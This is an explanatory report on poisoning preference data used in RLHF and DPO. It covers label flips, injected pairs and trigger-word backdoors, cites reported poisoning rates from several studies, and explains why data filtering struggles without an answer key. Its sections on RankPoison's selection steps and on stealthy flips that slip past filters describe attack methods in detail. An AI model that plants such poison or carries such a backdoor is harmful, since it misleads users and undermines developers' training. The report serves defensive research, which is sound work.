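# Limits of data filtering as a defence against poisoned preference data

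## How does preference data train a model, and where can it be tampered with?

Preference data records people's judgements of a language model's responses. Each entry, called a preference pair, contains a prompt, two responses to it and a label marking the better one. AI developers train chatbots on large collections of these pairs because most people can pick the better of two answers, even though nobody can write full rules for what makes an answer helpful or harmless.

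Anyone who can change the labels or add pairs can change the trained model. Researchers call this preference poisoning. The obvious remedy is to filter the data by removing or relabelling suspect pairs before training. Whether this works depends on how poisoned pairs differ from clean ones, and understanding that difference requires knowing how training uses a pair.

### From comparisons to behaviour

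The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce responses that people will probably prefer. It became famous with ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF as one part of what is now a longer training sequence. Developers now also use reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. They use preference training for qualities that no program can check, such as tone and style.

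Most later work follows a method from OpenAI, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They started from GPT-3, which had only learned to continue text. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate them, a step called supervised fine-tuning. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors then ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs. Any two contractors agreed on a pair about 73% of the time.

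The pairs then train a reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward. The link between rewards and human choices is a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(people prefer A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded labels most probable, so for each pair it minimises the loss

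loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

The loss is small when the response labelled the winner already has a much higher reward than the other, and large when it has a lower one. The formula is the same whether or not the label is correct.

In the last step, policy optimisation, the language model itself changes. Ouyang and colleagues used an algorithm with the name proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and PPO adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far. If p(y) is the probability of response y under the model in training and q(y) its probability under the fine-tuned model from the first step, PPO maximises the average of

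r(y) − β log(p(y) / q(y))

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is there because a reward model is only accurate on text fairly close to what it was trained on.

Best-of-N sampling is a simpler alternative. The language model writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model picks the one with the highest reward, and the developer fine-tunes the language model on the picks. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024), an early study of preference poisoning, used 32 responses per prompt and repeated the cycle three times. With either method, the reward model scores all the new responses and no human reads them. These include responses to questions that no labeller considered, and any mistake the reward model learned from the labels affects those scores.

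Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the language model that maximises the objective above satisfies r(y) = β log(p(y) / q(y)) + c, where c depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so c cancels. The DPO loss is therefore the same as the earlier loss, with β log(p(y) / q(y)) in place of the reward. Each training step makes the labelled winner more probable and the loser less probable, with the most weight on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

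### One pair with two labels

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets. Response A warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken some of these medicines, and suggests asking a pharmacist. Response B says that painkillers and blood-pressure tablets never interact. A labeller marks A as better.

Partway through training, the reward model gives A a reward of 0.5 and B a reward of 0. The formula then gives a 62% probability that people prefer A. The loss on this pair is −log 0.62, or 0.47, and the next training step raises A's reward relative to B's. The size of that change depends on the slope of the loss, here 0.38, which is the probability the model still gives to B, the wrong answer.

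Now suppose someone reverses the label, recording B as the winner but leaving the prompt and both responses unchanged. The loss rises to 0.97, and the step now narrows the gap, with a slope of 0.62. The false label therefore has a stronger effect than the true one did, and the effect would be stronger still if the reward model already strongly favoured A. Whatever the rewards are, reversing the label changes the slope by a total of 1, which here is 0.38 in one direction plus 0.62 in the other.

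*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proves the corresponding result for DPO on a simplified class of language models. Reversing a label shifts the gradient, the direction in which training moves the model, by an amount that does not depend on the model's current state. An attacker who has the dataset can therefore calculate the effect of each reversal in advance and choose a set that adds up to the desired effect. The chosen reversals need not be the ones that look most absurd to a reader.

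One false label among tens of thousands of pairs changes almost nothing. Suppose, though, that a few hundred false labels all favour responses that play down the risk of a medicine. The reward model learns to give careless medical answers higher rewards. In best-of-N sampling, a careless answer among the 32 candidates then tends to win and become a training example, which makes careless answers more common among the next round's candidates. Baumgärtner and colleagues saw this kind of growth from round to round in most of their experiments. DPO has no intermediate stage, so the false labels directly raise the probability of careless answers.

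### Kinds of poisoning

The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, defines poisoning broadly as an attack during the training stage. It dates the first known example to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything, which the usual performance measures tend to reveal. The attacks that matter most for preference data change one part of the model's behaviour without affecting the rest.

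Attackers can do this by changing existing pairs or by adding new ones. The ibuprofen example is a label flip. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026), a later paper about defences, formally defines this attack as choosing at most K of the N pairs and swapping the winner and loser in each. The number of pairs and their text stay the same. An injected pair is one that the attacker wrote and added, so the dataset grows. In both cases, the poisoning rate is the share of training pairs the attacker controls.

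Label flips and injected pairs give a filter different evidence to work with. In a label flip, all the text is genuine, so searching it for odd wording turns up nothing, and the only evidence is that the label fits the responses badly. An injected pair contains the attacker's own text, which may leave traces, but its label can be reasonable. In one of their recipes, Baumgärtner and colleagues took a prompt from a public dataset and had a language model write a reply much like the one people had preferred, but with a favourable or unfavourable mention of a chosen company or group. They paired it with the reply people had rejected and labelled the new one as better. They also trained a reward model on unpoisoned data, and it agreed with about 80% of these labels on one of their two datasets and about 58% on the other. A filter that looks only for wrong labels would therefore let most of those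 pairs through.

Attacks also differ in when the planted behaviour appears. Backdoor behaviour appears only when the prompt contains a trigger the attacker chose. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, imagined a dishonest labeller who writes harmful requests, ends each with a secret word and marks the more harmful response as better. They simulated this by adding the word to prompts in an existing dataset and reversing the labels, so the poison was a label flip with an altered prompt. The reward models behaved normally on prompts without the word. A 7-billion-parameter reward model with 10% of its data poisoned ranked 74.1% of ordinary test pairs correctly, against 73.1% for an unpoisoned one, so the usual tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

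The attack in *Best-of-Venom* has no trigger, so the planted opinion can appear in answer to any question. In the strongest cases it appeared in nearly all answers, relevant or not, which users would notice. But a filter can't search for a repeated trigger string, as it can with most backdoors, which usually need the same trigger in many training pairs.

### Points of entry

Several parties handle a preference pair before training, and each could change it. The first is the annotator, who compares the responses. Annotators sometimes control more than the label. In the Anthropic dataset that Rando and Tramèr used, the same person chose the prompt and judged the responses. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) notes that Anthropic let these workers talk to the model about anything they liked, which would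 allow a worker to include a trigger phrase.

Developers often work with annotators through a labelling platform. Ouyang and colleagues hired their roughly 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Someone with access to a platform's records could change labels after honest annotators had submitted them, and someone with many worker accounts could submit false labels in bulk.

Human labelling is expensive, so many developers download a public dataset instead of collecting comparisons themselves. A poisoned pair in such a dataset reaches everyone who trains on it. Some public datasets are in turn built from other sources. Stanford Human Preferences, one of the two datasets that Baumgärtner and colleagues poisoned, takes its labels from Reddit votes, so anyone who voted on those threads was in effect an annotator.

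The last route is feedback from a chatbot's own users. Casper and colleagues warn that companies looking to save money will use it freely, and Rando and Tramèr consider a service that automatically feeds ratings from millions of untrusted people into training. The fact that an attack is possible at each of these points does not show how likely it is.

A poisoned preference pair can also affect training twice, because developers often reuse the preferred responses from a preference dataset as examples for supervised fine-tuning. An injected response then trains the language model to write the attacker's text, and the same pair trains the reward model to score that text highly.

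### Filtering, misses and false alarms

A filter makes an error when it keeps a poisoned pair (a miss) or when it removes or relabels an honest one (a false alarm). Most filters give each pair a suspicion score and act on the pairs that score above a threshold, so lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

Because poisoned pairs are rare, a filter can easily remove more honest pairs than poisoned ones. If 1% of a dataset of 40,000 pairs is poisoned, a filter that catches 90% of the poisoned pairs and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones removes 360 poisoned pairs and 1,980 honest ones. About six in seven of the removed pairs are honest. Forty poisoned pairs remain, and the poisoning rate falls to about 0.1%. Whether that is a success depends on how little poison an attack needs and on what the model would have learned from the removed honest pairs. If those pairs mostly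 express unusual opinions or cover rare topics, the model gets less training on them.

Yang and colleagues, in their paper on defences, split the harm similarly. They compare training on attacked data with a defence applied to ordinary training on clean data. They write the difference between the two gradients as the sum of the distortion that the defence would cause even if no labels had been flipped and the effect of the flips that survive it. A defender cannot measure either term directly, because in their set-up the defender has the possibly poisoned dataset and an upper limit on the number of flips, but no list of the flipped pairs and no clean labels to compare with.

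Most defenders still start with filtering because it happens before the compute-heavy part of training, leaves the training algorithm unchanged, and produces a cleaned dataset that can be used for PPO, best-of-N or DPO. Filtering also has a long record against other kinds of poisoning. Baumgärtner and colleagues call detection of poisoned data the most widely used defence against them, and NIST lists it first among mitigations both for attacks that degrade a whole model and for backdoors.

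Data filtering assumes that poisoned samples typically differ from ordinary ones, according to NIST. It can also require ground truth, meaning correct answers known independently of the labels. One early filter, for example, adds each training example in turn and discards those that lower the model's accuracy, which a developer can't measure without ground truth. Preference data generally comes without any. NIST adds that filters of this kind work better when the attacker controls a fairly large share of the data and worse against stealthy attacks. Most of the backdoor defences NIST reviews, including filters, were built for image classifiers and fixed trigger patterns, where anyone who looks at a mislabelled picture of a stop sign can see the error.

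## Why is there no answer key for preference labels?

A preference pair, unlike a picture of a stop sign, does not show whether its label is right. This explains much of the trouble that filters have. Some researchers conclude that nobody can check preference labels at all, which is too strong if taken literally.

### The argument

Developers collect human comparisons because they can't write down or compute what they want. Lambert treats this inability as the core problem behind RLHF. If a program could calculate how good a response was, developers would train the model against it and wouldn't need labellers.

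To separate right labels from wrong ones perfectly, a filter would have to work out which response in every pair is better. A developer who had a program that could do this would not need the labels. So wherever developers need the labels, no perfect filter exists. A real filter has to use a proxy, which is a feature that tends to accompany wrong labels, such as disagreement with other annotators or with another model.

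Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied label flips in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*. They argue that because a label only expresses somebody's subjective preference, "there is no gold standard to compare against" when a developer tries to verify it. Elsewhere they make the slightly weaker claim that such checking is very challenging, if not impossible.

Casper and colleagues make a similar point about testing reward models. Developers mostly use reward models when they do not know the true reward function, so they cannot test a reward model against it. Instead they train a language model with the reward model and ask people to judge the results. Both the training and the test rely on human approval, so a mistake in one is likely to recur in the other. The passage does not discuss data filtering, but a developer who suspects poisoned labels has the same difficulty.

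Wu and colleagues hold that no correct answer exists, while Casper and colleagues hold only that the developer doesn't know it. Whether ibuprofen interacts with blood-pressure tablets has a correct answer, which a pharmacist could supply. But there is no correct answer to which of two limericks is funnier, beyond what people happen to like. A label on the limericks can be false only because the annotator misreported a preference or someone changed the record afterwards. Whether the label is poisoned therefore depends on how it was produced or altered, and the pair doesn't show this. If 60% of honest people prefer limerick A, a label in favour of B could come from an attacker or from one of the other 40%, and the two records would be identical.

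Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) discuss poisoning in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, a position paper on attacks against language models. They object that attackers' goals have become hard to enumerate, that researchers no longer have a good notion of what makes an effective poison, and that training runs cost too much for anyone to establish clean baselines. These objections don't depend on preference labels lacking correct answers. They also point out that helpfulness and harmlessness are subjective, which makes the success of an attack subjective too. A defender may therefore lack an answer key for the finished model's behaviour as well as for the labels.

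### Honest disagreement

The missing answer key matters more because honest annotators often disagree, so a label that goes against the consensus stands out less. Casper and colleagues collect figures from three RLHF projects in which annotators agreed with one another, or with the researchers, between 63% and 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

Much of this disagreement reflects differing preferences rather than error. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual judgements behind two public datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. Excluding pairs on which everyone was nearly indifferent, annotators disagreed about the better response on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers sorted samples of these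 disputed pairs by cause, allowing several causes per pair. Length was the most common cause, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and annotators had to choose between an answer of 356 words and one of 53. Factual errors and other defects played a part in only 14% and 24% of the sampled pairs, respectively. The researchers agreed only moderately on how to sort the pairs, but errors would have to be several times more common to change this conclusion.

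*Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024) attributes 37% of disagreement over preference labels to people applying the same criterion with different thresholds, 29% to people using different criteria and 28% to subjectivity. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that some tasks may have no single correct preference, since the caution that suits a safety-critical question can irritate someone who is just chatting.

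If a developer checked doubtful labels by asking the same people again, a fair number of honest labels would fail. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, ten participants judged the same pairs of responses twice, three days apart. They picked the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% where they had first called one response much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. If each judgement independently matched a person's settled view with the same probability, that probability would be 80%, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The sample is tiny, and the responses drew on participants' own lives, so the exact rate may not carry over to ordinary preference data.

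Showing annotators their recorded choices worked no better in the one experiment that comes close to testing it. Wenbin Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 online participants to compare AI responses and to justify each choice on the next page. Four times per person, that page presented the rejected response as the one they had chosen. Participants noticed 9% of these swaps, and some praised the substituted response in detail. The result suggests that a developer who suspects tampering on a labelling platform can't rely on this kind of check to expose it, though the page did not show the two responses side by side, and a better confirmation screen might help.

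Wenbin Wu also describes a large error that involved no attacker. A scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used public preference dataset, went unnoticed for months after release. The corrected scores favoured a different response in nearly half of the examples. People eventually found the bug by reading the data, which suggests that inspection can work but that nobody had done enough of it.

### Harmful text in honest data

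Toxic examples can be dropped from a set of web pages, but dropping them from a safety dataset would ruin it, because the reward model learns from them what to penalise. In the procedure that Rando and Tramèr attacked, honest annotators write prompts designed to draw out harmful behaviour and then mark the less harmful of two responses. Honest safety data therefore contains many requests for dangerous help, along with responses that provide it. The same content would look normal in a poisoned pair, even next to a trigger word.

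Which response an annotator preferred is better evidence of poisoning than the text, but weaker evidence than one might expect. Sometimes both responses are harmful, and an honest annotator still has to prefer one. People also disagree about when a model should refuse. In the MultiPref sample, Zhang and colleagues linked 16% of the disputed pairs to refusals on safety grounds and 20% to a choice between two refusals. Annotators split, for example, over a prompt asking for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, where one response rejected the idea and the other listed some methods. A filter that treats every vote for the more compliant response as an attack would also remove sincere votes, and a model trained on the remaining data would probably refuse too often.

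### The value of a flag

A hypothetical example shows how honest disagreement affects a filter. Suppose a developer has 10,000 preference pairs, and an attacker has reversed the labels on 500 of them. A person or model judges every pair, and the developer removes those whose labels this checker disagrees with. The checker disagrees with 75% of the poisoned labels and 25% of the honest ones, and the latter rate is within the range of disagreement among honest annotators.

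| | Honest pairs | Poisoned pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Removed | 2,375 | 375 | 2,750 |
| Kept | 7,125 | 125 | 7,250 |

Filtering lowers the poisoning rate from 5% to 1.7%, but it also removes a quarter of the honest data. Only 13.6% of the removed pairs are poisoned.

The 75% follows from the 25% disagreement rate if the attacker picked pairs at random. The checker would have disagreed with 25% of those pairs' original labels, so it agrees with the reversed label in those cases and disagrees in the other 75%. Disagreement is therefore three times as likely for a poisoned pair as for an honest one. But honest pairs outnumber poisoned ones by 19 to 1, so the odds that a flag is right are 3 to 19. For half of the flags to be right, the checker would have to disagree with only about 4% of the honest labels and still catch 75% of the poisoned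 pairs, and all the agreement rates above imply far more disagreement than that.

An attacker who avoids obvious cases does even better. On pairs where the checker does no better than chance, it catches half of the reversed labels. If all 500 reversed labels are on such pairs, 250 survive filtering, and 3.4% of the 7,375 remaining pairs are still poisoned.

After filtering, all 7,250 remaining labels match the checker's opinion, so a reward model trained on them learns only judgements that the checker would have made anyway. If the developer reverses the flagged labels instead of removing the pairs, all 10,000 labels match the checker, and the annotators' choices have no influence. This shows the circularity of the original argument, since a checker that deserved such trust could have done the labelling.

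The choice of which annotators to remove can change what a model learns from preference data. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for annotators with highly inconsistent answers in two RLHF datasets. Excluding them reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many annotations were never genuine preferences, because people often answer without holding an opinion, so the filtered verdicts may well be better. A developer without an answer key can't confirm that from the verdicts, so the decision to filter has to rest on the view that consistent people are the right people to learn from.

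### Where the argument goes too far

The argument is weakest where it moves from "nobody can write the program" to "nobody can check the label". As Casper and colleagues note, RLHF relies on people recognising good behaviour more easily than they can define or demonstrate it, and this also helps anyone checking labels. Someone who could not write the best possible answer about ibuprofen may still recognise a dangerous one. A filter does need the kind of knowledge that the labels supply, but the developer can get more of it by asking another person, so the obstacles are cost and reliability rather than logical impossibility.

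Checking every pair by hand takes about as much work as labelling the dataset again. Checking a random sample takes less work, but 200 pairs from the invented dataset would include about ten poisoned ones. Those ten might raise suspicion if their labels were absurd, but about 490 other poisoned pairs would remain unfound.

How reliably people spot bad data depends on the material. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checked summaries written by a model and missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. In an older study of poisoned training data, *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022), 48 experts hired from three data-labelling companies looked for poison from 16 different attacks. In some settings they missed at least 85% of it, and they did much worse when the attacker had altered the content and left the label alone. An injected preference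 pair with a reasonable label presents an inspector with a similar problem, although the study did not test preference pairs.

Some pairs do have an answer key. A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, and a reference work can settle many medical or historical claims. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends fact-checking and expert labels for the familiar case in which annotators prefer a fluent wrong answer. The argument fails for these pairs, but they make up a limited share of the problem, since developers use preference data mainly for qualities that no program can check. Even when the facts can be checked, they may not decide the label. One response can be more accurate while the other is clearer or kinder, and an honest annotator may weigh these qualities differently from the checker.

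Other labels are plainly wrong, and a reader can tell without consulting a reference. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* describes a close reading of part of the Anthropic dataset that found pairs where the rejected response was clearly better, for instance because only that response addressed what the user meant. Nobody suspects an attack on that dataset, so a plainly wrong label doesn't prove sabotage. Removing such labels is still a good idea whoever produced them, and it also removes an attacker's labels if they are equally blatant.

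Developers can also create an answer key by setting rules. If a company's policy forbids the model from giving instructions for a weapon, a label that favours such instructions over a refusal is wrong, even if the annotator sincerely preferred them. Clear rules like this let a checker identify wrong labels in part of the safety data. They don't help with requests that the policy leaves to judgement, such as the one about the pet.

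In one experiment, blatant label errors did less damage than subtle ones. Wenbin Wu reversed 30% of the labels used to train two reward models, choosing either the pairs with the widest gap in reward or those with the narrowest. Reversing the wide-gap pairs, where one response was clearly ahead, left most of the training signal intact, while reversing the narrow-gap pairs almost destroyed it. Wu reversed a very large share of the labels and aimed for general damage, so the result doesn't show what a small, targeted attack would do. But a filter that catches every absurd label may still miss more damaging ones.

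### What many labels show together

A single reversed label may look like an honest opinion even when the rater's whole record does not. In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) studied how a manager can use such records when many raters each score a random selection of items. Some of the raters are reliable, meaning their errors are independent and they rank items roughly as the manager would. The others can collude, and they know how the reliable raters behave. The manager has no list of correct answers but can judge a small number of items personally. Steinhardt and his colleagues proved that even when most of the raters are dishonest, the manager can recover a set of items almost as good, on average, as the true best.

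The method uses the fact that reliable raters give similar scores. In a table with a row for each rater and a column for each item, their rows form one large group. Two raters rarely score the same item, so an algorithm first estimates which items each rater would rank highest, assuming that the whole table follows a small number of patterns. If a fraction α of the raters are reliable, at most 1/α separate groups can be as large as theirs. When 30% are reliable, for example, there are at most three candidate groups, and the manager can compare each with a few of their own judgements and keep the best match.

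The manager's personal judgements are indispensable once reliable raters are in the minority. Dishonest raters could then imitate the reliable ones exactly, but with the items shuffled, and no one could tell from the table alone which group was reliable. The manager's judgements also define reliability, so honest people whose tastes differ from the manager's would count as unreliable.

The theorem is more a proof of possibility than a practical method. The number of ratings it requires from each person grows as 1/(βα³ε⁴), where α is the share of reliable raters, β is the share of items to keep, and ε is the acceptable loss of average quality on a scale from 0 to 1. With 90% of raters reliable, half of the items kept and a loss of 0.1, the formula gives about 27,000 ratings per person, multiplied by a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. Steinhardt and colleagues think this requirement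 is probably higher than necessary. In the same setting, the manager must make several hundred judgements, again multiplied by an unspecified constant. The guarantee also covers only average quality, so an attack concentrated on one narrow topic could stay within the permitted loss.

Paying labellers is another way to use many labels without knowing the right ones. The scheme in *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) relies on the observation that if most people prefer A to B and B to C, an even larger majority tends to prefer A to C. Suppose that Ana compares A with B, Ben compares C with B, and Cal compares C with A. Ana earns a bonus if she and Ben both favour, or both reject, the first item in their pairs, and she pays a penalty if she and Cal do the same. If Ana really prefers A, A is probably a strong item and B a weak one. Ben is therefore more likely than Cal to favour C, so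 Ana does best by reporting her real preference. Chen and colleagues tested the scheme on data about sushi preferences and music listening. The data only roughly satisfied their assumptions, but honest answers still had the stronger incentive.

The scheme deters lazy or careless annotators better than saboteurs, who may be willing to lose part of a fee. Payments would also stay the same if every annotator reversed every label, so agreement alone can't distinguish this from honest labelling. The scheme also needs linked comparisons, but many preference datasets contain only two responses to each prompt. Ouyang and colleagues' rankings do link several responses, but each ranking came from one person, so it is consistent with itself whether or not that person was honest.

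Both methods depend on knowing who gave which label, and published datasets often omit this. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 originally included only the combined judgements for each pair, though Zhang and colleagues later released the individual ones. Without individual judgements, a developer can still look for signs of tampering in the dataset as a whole. Wenbin Wu detected the random reversal of 10% of labels from statistical differences between reward models, even though the reversal had lowered one model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The tests required either several trained models or a reference known to be clean, and they could not identify the reversed pairs.

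Developers can check preference labels only against something the labels do not contain, such as a fact, a written rule, a trusted person's judgement or an assumption about how honest annotators behave. The check is only as reliable as that outside information, and it becomes less reliable as honest people disagree more. When they are almost evenly divided on a question, a filter that uses only the pair and its label cannot tell a reversed label from a sincere one.

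## How much poison does it take when a reward model is trained first?

A filter can miss some poisoned pairs and still protect the model if too few remain to corrupt it. In the invented dataset of 10,000 pairs, filtering cut the poisoning rate from 5% to 1.7%. Whether 1.7% is low enough depends on the attack. Published experiments on RLHF report successful attacks at rates from 0.3% to 5%. Much of that range comes from differences in what the researchers measured. Some only corrupted a reward model, while others then used it to train a language model, which usually takes more poison to corrupt.

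### Corrupting the reward model

Rando and Tramèr trained reward models on about 42,500 pairs from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's dataset, starting from the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2. They added the trigger word to randomly chosen pairs and reversed the labels of those pairs. They then added the trigger to about 2,200 unseen prompts and counted how often the reward model still scored the less harmful response higher.

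Poisoning 212 pairs, or 0.5% of the data, cut this accuracy from 73.3% to 42.5% for the 7B model and from 76.3% to 45.1% for the 13B model. Without the trigger, both models scored about as well as unpoisoned ones. The 7B model's accuracy was 30.4% at 4% poison, and going beyond 5% had little further effect because the model was close to reversing all its judgements. An unpoisoned 7B model gets about 27% of these pairs wrong, so one that reversed every judgement on seeing the trigger would get about 27% right. With 10% poison, the 7B model got 27.2% right. The first 212 pairs therefore took it about two-thirds of the way to a complete reversal.

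The choice of trigger hardly mattered, and even a single dollar sign worked. The attacker also gained little by choosing the pairs with the most harmful responses instead of random ones.

Baumgärtner and colleagues injected pairs that praised or criticised one of six targets, including Coca-Cola, Pfizer and refugees. They tested praise and criticism of each target on two datasets, for a total of 24 attacks. They added 3,500 pairs to Stanford Human Preferences (1% of its size) and 2,000 to the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dataset (4.6%). Some of these pairs contrasted the planted opinion with its opposite. When they left those pairs out, the reward model favoured any mention of the target, whether positive or negative.

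Their hardest test compared a planted reply with the reply that people had originally preferred, a pairing that never occurred in training. An unpoisoned reward model scored the planted reply higher 22% of the time on the Anthropic data and 65% of the time on the Stanford data. After poisoning, the averages were 88% and 90%. Halving the dose on the Anthropic data still gave 86%, although the reward model became much worse at distinguishing the wanted attitude from the unwanted one. Reducing the dose on the Stanford data from 3,500 pairs to 2,000 gave 79%. Baumgärtner and colleagues did not train language models with these smaller doses.

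The lowest figure, 0.3%, comes from Wu and colleagues, whose attack had a much narrower goal. Their target was the single response that a clean reward model scored lowest in the dataset, and they tried to raise it above the others by reversing the labels of pairs in which the losing response closely resembled it. Their success rate is the share of other responses that the target outscores, so 100% means the target rose to the top of the ranking. With LLaMA-7B and a safety dataset of 30,000 pairs, about 90 reversed labels were enough. Pushing the best response to the bottom was equally easy.

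Wu and colleagues attribute the low figure largely to repetition in the data. The dataset covers a limited set of prompts and responses, so many responses are almost identical to the target, and reversing the label on any of them also raises the target's score. Their attacks needed more poison elsewhere. On Amazon product reviews, poisoning 1% of labels gave a success rate of 60% to 70%, and reaching 100% required poisoning 5%. In two of three simulated robot tasks, even 10% raised the target above only about half of its rivals. They repeated those experiments five times but ran the language experiment only once, and they never used the corrupted reward model to train a language model.

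### Reaching the finished model

Rando and Tramèr ran PPO with their poisoned 7B reward models, gave the resulting chatbots 224 test prompts with and without the trigger, and scored the answers with an unpoisoned reward model. The backdoor appeared only when about 5% of the pairs were poisoned, ten times the share that had disrupted the reward model, and was stronger at 10%. The 7B and 13B chatbots were about equally vulnerable, and both stayed harmless on prompts without the trigger.

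The requirement fell to 3% when PPO made a second pass over the prompts, but the backdoor was weaker than the one 5% poison produced in a single pass. It also fell to 3% when the poison was limited to conversations about one topic, murder, but that backdoor carried over poorly to other kinds of harm. Rando and Tramèr suspect that 5%, about 2,100 pairs in their dataset, would be impractical for a real attacker.

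Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the planted opinion became more common over three rounds of best-of-N training and ended up in at least 10% of answers. By that standard, 18 of the 24 attacks succeeded. In ten of them, all promoting a name, the opinion reached at least 95% of answers. Hostile opinions were harder to plant, and five of the hostile attacks ended at 3% or less. These figures cover only the answer that the reward model scored highest among several candidates for each prompt, so someone who got a single ordinary answer would probably see the planted opinion less often.

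Two thresholds separated most successful attacks from failed ones. With one exception, attacks failed when the reward model scored the planted reply above the originally preferred one in fewer than 82.8% of comparisons. In the exception, an attack on Coca-Cola, the figure was 71.4%, but the planted opinion still appeared in 11.2% of answers. Attacks succeeded whenever the language model already expressed the planted opinion in more than 5.3% of its samples before best-of-N training.

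Both numbers are cut-offs taken from 24 runs in which the attacker had also poisoned the supervised fine-tuning data, so they may not hold in other settings. A strongly corrupted reward model was not enough by itself to make the hostile opinion common in final answers. In the attack on Shell using the Stanford data, the reward model scored the hostile reply higher 91.6% of the time, yet the opinion appeared in only about 3% of final answers.

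An attacker can also aim for something the model already does. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, tried to make answers longer, which costs customers more when a provider charges by the token (a word or piece of a word). Their method, RankPoison, chooses which labels to reverse in three steps:

1. Find the pairs in which people preferred the shorter response.
2. Discard those where a clean reward model gives the two responses very different scores, since reversing them would damage the model's safety training.
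3. From the rest, reverse the labels on the pairs with the greatest difference in length, up to 5% of the dataset.

After PPO, the average answer of a LLaMA-7B model grew from 63 to 86 tokens, and 73.1% of its answers were longer than those of an unpoisoned model. Reversing a random 5% drawn from the pairs found in the first step gave an average of 74 tokens, and 57.1% of answers were longer, close to the roughly 50% expected from two equally wordy models. The careful selection also had a smaller side effect, raising the share of harmful answers from 7.4% to 9.9%, compared with 13.7% for random selection.

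The change in the reward model looked modest, with the longer response scoring higher in 50.2% of test pairs, up from 41.5%. This mild distortion was enough to alter the chatbot, whereas the 7B reward model with a trigger in 0.5% of its pairs was badly corrupted but left the chatbot unchanged. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues reversed 5% of labels to favour exclamation marks, and their measure of how often answers contained them rose from 1.7% to 76.3%.

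### Comparing the percentages

| Study | Poison | What counted as success | Language model trained with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 0.3%, about 90 label flips | One chosen response outscores nearly all others | None |
| Rando and Tramèr, reward model | 0.5%, 212 label flips with a trigger | Accuracy on triggered prompts falls to 42.5% | None |
| Rando and Tramèr, chatbot | 5%, about 2,100 label flips with a trigger | Harmful answers on any topic when the trigger is present | PPO |
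| Baumgärtner and colleagues | 1% or 4.6%, 3,500 or 2,000 injected pairs | Planted opinion in at least 10% of answers | Best-of-N |
| Wang and colleagues | 5%, about 16,500 label flips | Longer answers than an unpoisoned model on 73% of prompts | PPO |

These rates aren't directly comparable because the attacks have different effects. Moving one response up a ranking does far less than removing a chatbot's safeguards on every topic, and a chatbot that talks too much is less alarming than a hidden jailbreak or covert advertising. The order of the attacks also changes if they are ranked by the number of poisoned pairs instead of the percentage. Two studies report 5%, but one needed roughly eight times as many pairs as the other because its dataset was so much larger.

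Researchers haven't settled whether the share or the number of poisoned pairs matters more. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) studied pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and found that an attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples. In its fine-tuning experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, adding more clean data made little difference to the attack's success. If the same is true of preference data, a large dataset gives less protection than its low percentage of poisoned pairs suggests.

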